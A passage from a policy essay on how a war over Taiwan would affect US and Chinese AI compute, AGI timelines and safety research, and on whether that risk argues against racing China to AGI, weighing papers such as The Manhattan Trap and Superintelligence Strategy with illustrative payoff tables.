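| American output stays flat and Chinese output doubles each year | 8.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| American output rises by half each year and Chinese output halves each year | 8.0 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| Attacks stop production in both countries at once | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

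Without a war, the ratio of US to Chinese compute would reach about 12 after one year if both countries' additions grew 2.5 times. China therefore gains on the United States during the first year in every row. After three years, the United States still has about four times as much compute as China even in its worst case. After five years, the outcome could range from near parity to a larger American lead than today's.

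The second row is less likely than it looks, because it needs Chinese fabs to expand quickly while a war cuts them off from foreign machines, wafers and memory. The third row shows what would happen if those foreign supplies were essential. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that the United States might keep a good part of its advantage, because Washington would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, but that the balance depends on whose production grows faster.

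Each country could also attack the other's fabs. If China disabled American fabs with cyberattacks, the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese ones, and the larger American stock of chips might then be decisive, according to the forum post. If the United States bombed fabs on the Chinese mainland, it would risk nuclear war. Data centers are another target, and American compute is more concentrated in giant sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest data center in the world, and Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of its capacity. The size of Colossus 2 helps in training large models, but one successful act of sabotage there could do great harm.

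A lead in compute doesn't guarantee a lead in models. In the *AI 2027* simulation *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, the American lead after a theft is three months if the invasion happens in March 2026 and eight months if it happens in November, because American companies have had more time to install chips. The numbers depend on the fictional scenario, but a later cutoff would plausibly hurt the leader less.

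### Would the delay help AI safety?

Some people who worry about powerful AI want to slow its development so that researchers have time to learn how to control it and governments have time to write rules. The AI Futures Project, for example, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, though by agreement rather than war. A chip shortage would also slow development, and *Taiwan war timelines* acknowledges that the United States and China might sabotage each other badly enough to delay AGI significantly.

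A delay helps only if safety research continues during it. In the earlier example, a five-year halt in new chips moved AGI from two years away to four. Safety researchers would get more done in those four years than in two years of peace only if they worked at more than half their normal speed. If AGI were ten years away, the same halt would make it twelve and a half years away, and they would have to work at more than 80 percent of their normal speed.

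Safety researchers might well fail to get the compute they need during a war. Some safety work, such as mathematical theory or the study of small models, needs little compute. But researchers studying how frontier models behave have to run them many times, and they would compete for chips with the armed forces and with customers paying twice the prewar price. Academics and small nonprofits would probably lose access first because they rent their compute.

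Some of the delay could also disappear later. Algorithms would keep improving during the shortage, and governments would pay for new fabs in several countries. When those fabs opened, companies could soon train much larger models than before, using methods that had improved for years. Safety researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang. Regulators would have less warning than under steady growth.

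The larger worry in *Taiwan war timelines* is that leaders would begin to take AGI seriously during the fighting. It predicts attacks on fabs and data centers, assassinations, and secret AGI programs like the Manhattan Project, with little room for safety research and even less for cooperation between the two countries. This is one forum author's speculation, but each step is plausible. A government that thought AGI could win the war would have a strong reason to hide its progress and use its systems early.

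Wartime secrecy would damage safety work. Companies would publish less, so researchers couldn't check or build on other laboratories' results. Outside testers would need security clearances, which would exclude many of the people who now do this work. Employees who found a dangerous flaw would have fewer people they could legally tell. Commanders who expected to lose ships within days would also have reason to accept systems that nobody had fully tested.

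But tighter security could also help. If China can't steal American models, the United States keeps a longer lead and can more easily pause if its AI starts to behave dangerously. If Washington merged the American companies into one project, they would also stop racing each other. Both benefits depend on the government using its lead to be cautious, which seems less likely in a war it might lose. Yadav and Reason expected that if China seemed able to compete in developing transformative AI, Western countries would try to outpace it and run a higher risk of accidents. They were considering a scenario in which China captured TSMC's fabs in working order, which is unlikely, but Western countries could rush in the same way if China were catching up because American companies had lost their chip supply.

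If leaders on both sides kept treating AI as one useful technology among many, the outcome would be milder. The armed forces would take some of the chips, mostly for drones, intelligence and cyberattacks. Frontier development would slow for lack of compute but would not become a secret national project. Safety researchers would have more time and about as much freedom as before. This outcome is more likely if a war starts soon, for reasons unrelated to AI, and ends quickly.

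A war would almost certainly end US–China talks on AI. Beijing has broken off talks over much smaller disputes about Taiwan. It canceled several military dialogues and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022, and suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. The closer cooperation on AI safety that Xi proposed to Trump in November 2026 would be very unlikely to survive an invasion. Any agreement to limit AI training would be even harder to keep, because each side would need to inspect the other's data centers, and the inspections would show an enemy which sites to attack.

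A settlement after the war might reopen the subject, but it wouldn't necessarily help safety. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that if the fabs survived, Washington might loosen its export controls or give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML in exchange for peace. American leaders who didn't expect AGI might see this as a minor concession, or even as a way to sell more chips. Even if the war at first cut both countries off from new compute, China could end up better supplied than before.

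## Is the risk of war a reason not to race China to AGI?

A war over Taiwan would probably slow AI research, push it into secrecy and end the talks between Washington and Beijing. If racing to AGI makes such a war more likely, that is a reason not to race. Some writers think the dangers of a race, including war, are reason enough to hold back. Others think holding back would be even more dangerous.

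The answer depends largely on what racing means. *Against racing to AGI* defines a country as racing if the main aim of its decisions about frontier AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids anything that would slow its own companies and tries to slow its rivals. By this definition, competing to sell AI products isn't racing, and neither are export controls whose only purpose is to keep good chips out of Chinese missiles.

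### The argument step by step

Applied to Taiwan, the argument against racing goes like this:

1. If the United States races, each country will come to fear that the other's AI could defeat it for good.
2. That fear makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.
3. The expected loss from war is greater than the expected gain from reaching AGI first.
4. So the United States shouldn't race.

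*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) comes closest to making this argument in full. It warns that the United States could lose the race, that the race could start a war, and that people could lose control of superintelligent AI. It says a race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to become a war, but it spends only two sentences on the island and cites three other works in support. One of them, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), offers little support because the cited passage, which says that rising tensions around Taiwan "could have extensive consequences", is about the damage and not about how an AI race affects those tensions.

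Other versions of the argument depend even less on Taiwan, and most of the case against racing would hold even if TSMC made its chips elsewhere. *The Manhattan Trap* never mentions Taiwan, though it names chip plants among the targets a frightened rival might attack. *Against racing to AGI* doesn't mention Taiwan either. It lists preventive war as one of five catastrophic risks but says much more about nuclear instability. It also shares two authors with the *Triple Risk* paper, so the two shouldn't be counted as independent support.

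*The Manhattan Trap* gives the fullest account of how fear could lead to war. If Chinese spies can steal American models, China keeps pace and the race gains America little. If American security is good enough to stop them, Beijing may decide that only force can keep America from pulling ahead. Better security at AI companies, which nearly everyone who worries about AI recommends, could therefore make an attack more tempting. The paper adds that Beijing might launch a limited attack, betting that the conflict would not escalate. It discusses attacks on American AI projects, but the bet would look better for an attack on fabs in Taiwan, because that would not hit American soil.

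Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, also want the two countries to cooperate, but they start from nearly the opposite assumption, that no country can keep AGI to itself. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, says in *New Article with Grace Werner* that China will inevitably have powerful AI, so Washington should compete hard in some areas and work with Beijing to make both countries' systems safe. According to *Against racing to AGI*, one of Brundage and Werner's reasons is that extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, which makes catching up easier than pulling ahead.

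If Brundage and Werner are right, nobody can win the AI race decisively and Beijing has no good reason to fight over it. The risk of war could still be a reason not to race, because two governments that wrongly believed a decisive victory was possible could go to war over it.

### Does the loss outweigh the gain?

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example that can test the third premise, although the paper uses it to explain why a rational state might race despite the danger. In the example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares above all about survival will race, because racing carries the lower risk.

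Now suppose that racing also makes a war over Taiwan more likely. If the war were as bad as losing control of superintelligence, racing would have to raise its probability by more than 10 percentage points to change the decision. The threshold would be 20 points if the war were half as bad, and 50 if it were a fifth as bad. In the earlier example, where the risk of war rises near AGI, racing added 11 points when AGI was two years away, but that figure was invented and high. On these numbers, the danger to Taiwan changes the decision only if the war would probably go nuclear, or if other dangers have already made the choice close.

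An agreement changes the decision much more easily than the risk of war does. If a treaty cut the chance that China builds superintelligence from 20 percent to under 10, holding back would be the better choice even if the calculation left out war. The case against racing therefore depends more on whether cooperation is possible than on how dangerous the Taiwan Strait is.

People who think cooperation is hopeless usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* starts from payoffs like these, then lowers the value of both countries racing because of the risks, lowers the value of racing alone because the lead may not be decisive, and raises the value of mutual restraint because of the benefits of cooperation. The result is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as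 it expects the other to do the same. *The Manhattan Trap* reaches the same conclusion with different numbers.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | *Against racing to AGI* | *The Manhattan Trap* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The other races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It should hold back if the chance that the other does is above | never | 33% | 11% |

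Suppose the other country holds back with probability *p*. With the payoffs from *The Manhattan Trap*, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. But *Against racing to AGI* warns readers to take only the order of its numbers seriously, and the order shows only that some level of trust would be enough, not whether that level is 11 percent or 90 percent.

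Every adjustment in the table could also go the other way. Someone who thought that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest would again value racing alone above mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, also hope that self-interest could bring countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. So far that hope rests on models like these, which assume that governments are well informed and put survival first.

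### The case for keeping the lead

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that limiting China's access to chips gives American companies more time for safety. If China is well behind, they can use part of their lead to build AI more carefully and still reach AGI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024, in a passage that the *Triple Risk* paper quotes, that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" parts of it to do extra safety work during the most dangerous stage. Washington could then set up international safety rules from a position of strength.

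It follows that holding back alone would be a mistake. If only American companies slow down, Chinese companies catch up, and the American companies lose the lead that would have let them be cautious. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, but argues that nobody can be certain of that and that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

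Supporters of faster development also point out that researchers learn more about controlling advanced AI from advanced systems than from weak ones, and that advanced systems may soon do some of the research themselves. These are good reasons not to stop development altogether. But if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

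The *Triple Risk* paper doubts that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. It says the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. It also objects that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first.

The American lead may also be small. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safeguards for such a brief advantage. Even a brief lead could be very valuable, though, if AI were improving itself quickly at the time.

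A longer US lead gives more time for safety work but also gives Beijing more to fear, which is a problem for Taiwan. Amodei's strategy therefore works best if the lead is long enough to allow caution but short enough that Beijing still expects to catch up. Nobody knows how long that is, and Washington can't control the lead precisely with export licenses.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* offers an alternative to both racing and trusting Beijing, which Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Any country that made a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so none would try. The sabotage could range from covert interference to open attacks on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already more or less in this situation. To keep it stable, they want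 governments to tell each other clearly how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and make them easier for rivals to observe.

They present preventive action as a serious possibility, recalling that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But Washington didn't do it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In the closest precedent, then, a much stronger country let a feared rival go ahead.

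In their April 2025 post *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question the comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which an attack is hard to mistake and retaliation is devastating. *Against racing to AGI*, which cites their post, finds several similar weaknesses. Sabotage can halt the largest training projects for a while, but algorithms and chips keep improving, so a dangerous project may eventually not need a huge data center. The threat also works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it. A government that wrongly suspected a secret project might attack a harmless building. If companies learned to protect their data centers from hackers, governments could threaten them only with missiles. The paper still doesn't reject deterrence, because it could allow time for cooperation.

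The effect of sabotage on Taiwan is unclear. In the earlier example with invented scores, if Beijing made the winner-take-all assumption, it would attack the fabs if the net cost of war was below 20 points, because the United States still had a 20 percent chance of getting far ahead despite spying and copying. If the threat of sabotage cut that chance to 10 percent, as an attack on the fabs would, AI would no longer give Beijing a reason to attack them. But if relying on sabotage also brought a 5 percent chance of a wider war that Beijing scored as a 200-point loss, Beijing would attack the fabs if the net cost was below 10 points. Taiwan would be safer than it was without the threat of sabotage, but there would be a new risk of a war starting somewhere else.

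Sabotage might also gradually stop working as American data centers became harder to damage. Taiwan's fabs would then be among the few parts of the American supply chain still easy to attack. To avoid this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its own chips, which would help once the new plants were running.

### Slowing down lengthens the exposure

If American AI advanced more slowly, Beijing would have less reason to fear sudden defeat. But the United States would also take longer to reach AGI, leaving more years in which a war over Taiwan could cut off its chips before it got there. That complicates the case for slowing down, but racing has a problem too, because Beijing would probably be most afraid in the last stretch before AGI.

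The next table reuses the invented 2 percent yearly chance of war, which rises to 8 percent in the last two years before AGI and returns to 2 percent once AGI arrives. In this table, the chance rises only if Beijing fears American AI and the United States still depends on Taiwan's chips, a dependence that ends after 2032.

| Path | AGI arrives at the end of | War before AGI | War from 2027 through 2036 |
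|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 2028 | 15% | 28% |
| Short slowdown, Beijing still afraid | 2031 | 20% | 28% |
| Short slowdown, Beijing reassured | 2031 | 10% | 18% |
| Long slowdown | 2036 | 18% | 18% |

A short slowdown doesn't help if it fails to reassure Beijing. It postpones the dangerous two years, but not until after American dependence ends, and it leaves American AI exposed for longer. A long slowdown delays those years until the dependence has ended, but more of the ordinary risk of war then comes before AGI. In the best row, the delay is modest and Beijing believes it has nothing to fear.

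The result depends on how AGI would affect the dispute once it was built. If American AGI made Taiwan completely safe, the ten-year risk of war from racing would fall from 28 to 15 percent, below the 18 percent for the long slowdown. The risk for a short slowdown that reassured Beijing would be lower still, at 10 percent. Someone who expects AGI to settle the dispute peacefully therefore has reason to prefer racing, but only to a slowdown that is very long or that Beijing doesn't trust.

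A slowdown could also prolong US dependence on chips made in Taiwan. Demand for AI chips is funding much of TSMC's expansion in Arizona, so TSMC might build there more slowly if AI companies ordered fewer chips.

### The 2026 pacing debate and the talks with Beijing

Slowing AI development became a mainstream proposal in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. It also reported that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

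President Trump disagreed. The *Triple Risk* paper quotes his reply that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States is leading China and will continue to. It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August stressed the importance of measures that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

Amodei's proposal is compatible with his support for chip limits, and combining the two could lower the risk of war over Taiwan. China would stay behind, but American AI would be less likely to leap ahead in a few months, and sudden shifts in power are the most likely to cause a preventive war. But Beijing would have to trust American companies' word that they had paused. To China, a pause by companies that keep their chips and deny them to everyone else could look like a way to make the American lead permanent.

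The two governments have started to talk about AI directly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes their agreement, following the Beijing summit in May, to set up an official dialogue. It recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks at home without waiting for a binding treaty. Axios reported that after Xi's visit to Washington in September, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The plainer name is thin evidence, but it fits a leadership that doesn't seem convinced superintelligence is near.

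Xi has since proposed closer work on AI safety, but the talks have produced no known limit on what either country may build. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* explains part of the reason. The Trump administration has narrowed its cooperation on AI safety with other countries to cybersecurity and keeping AI under human control, the areas where it accepts that a catastrophe could threaten national security. Those are fairly good subjects for rivals to discuss, since neither gains if the other loses control of its AI.

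Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, thinks the talks should aim to let each side see enough of what the other is doing, and that Washington shouldn't trade chips for promises. She notes that only five of China's ten leading developers had published any safety results with a new model in the past year. Her standard also makes sense for Taiwan, because better information about the other side's AI would make a war by misjudgment less likely. But Beijing tends to suspend talks when it is angry about Taiwan, so the incident channel could close in the crisis where it would be most useful. The channel would help much more if both governments promised in advance to keep it open.

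### What each policy would change

The table compares five policies by the six ways AI could change the risk of war. "Down" means the policy would lower the risk in that way, "up" means it would raise it, and a dash means it would have little effect.

| Policy | Seizing the fabs | Denying them to America | Silicon shield | Timing | America's willingness to fight | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
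| Sell China more AI chips | down | down | down | down | – | down |
| Tighten chip controls | up | up | up | up | – | up |
| Move chipmaking to the US | – | down | – | up at first | up | – |
| Reassure Beijing that the US won't back independence | – | – | – | down | up | down |
| Agree verified limits on AI | – | down | – | down | – | down |

The first two rows make selling chips look much better than it is. The main reasons for controls, a weaker Chinese military in the 2030s and more time for safety, are not among the six. The effects are also small, since losing the best AI chips made up only 0.02 of China's cost of war in the earlier example. Selling chips also requires Beijing to let them in, which it mostly refused to do with the H200.

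Moving chip production to the United States gives Beijing a reason to act against Taiwan before the new plants open, and gives Washington less reason to defend Taiwan afterwards. Public promises of quick independence from Taiwanese chips strengthen Beijing's incentive without adding any production capacity. American officials could weaken that incentive by making fewer such promises, without slowing construction.

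Reassurance is the only policy in the table that directly addresses the political dispute. A threat to defend Taiwan deters Beijing only if Beijing also thinks it won't lose the island for good by holding back. Beijing may read reassurance as weakness, which is why the table has "up" under America's willingness to fight. Washington can reduce that risk by delivering the weapons Taiwan has already bought while repeating that it does not support independence. Trump is doing the reverse by treating the $14 billion arms package as a bargaining chip.

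The table shows no way that verified limits on AI would raise the risk of war, but they are the hardest option to achieve. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why arms control is so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a country is keeping its promise, but not so much that they learn its military secrets, and for most weapons no such level of inspection exists. AI in general is a bad candidate for arms control because armies and businesses use the same systems everywhere. The paper argues that superintelligence is a better candidate, since a project to build it would need enormous data centers that satellites can see, and no economy depends on it yet.

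This could change, according to the paper, if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with far less compute. Taiwan's role in chipmaking is another reason limits would be easier to agree on soon. Inspectors can start to estimate how much compute exists by counting chips, which is simplest while a few plants on the island make nearly all of the best ones. As production grows in Arizona and at SMIC, inspectors will have more plants to watch, including some in China that they could enter only with Beijing's permission.
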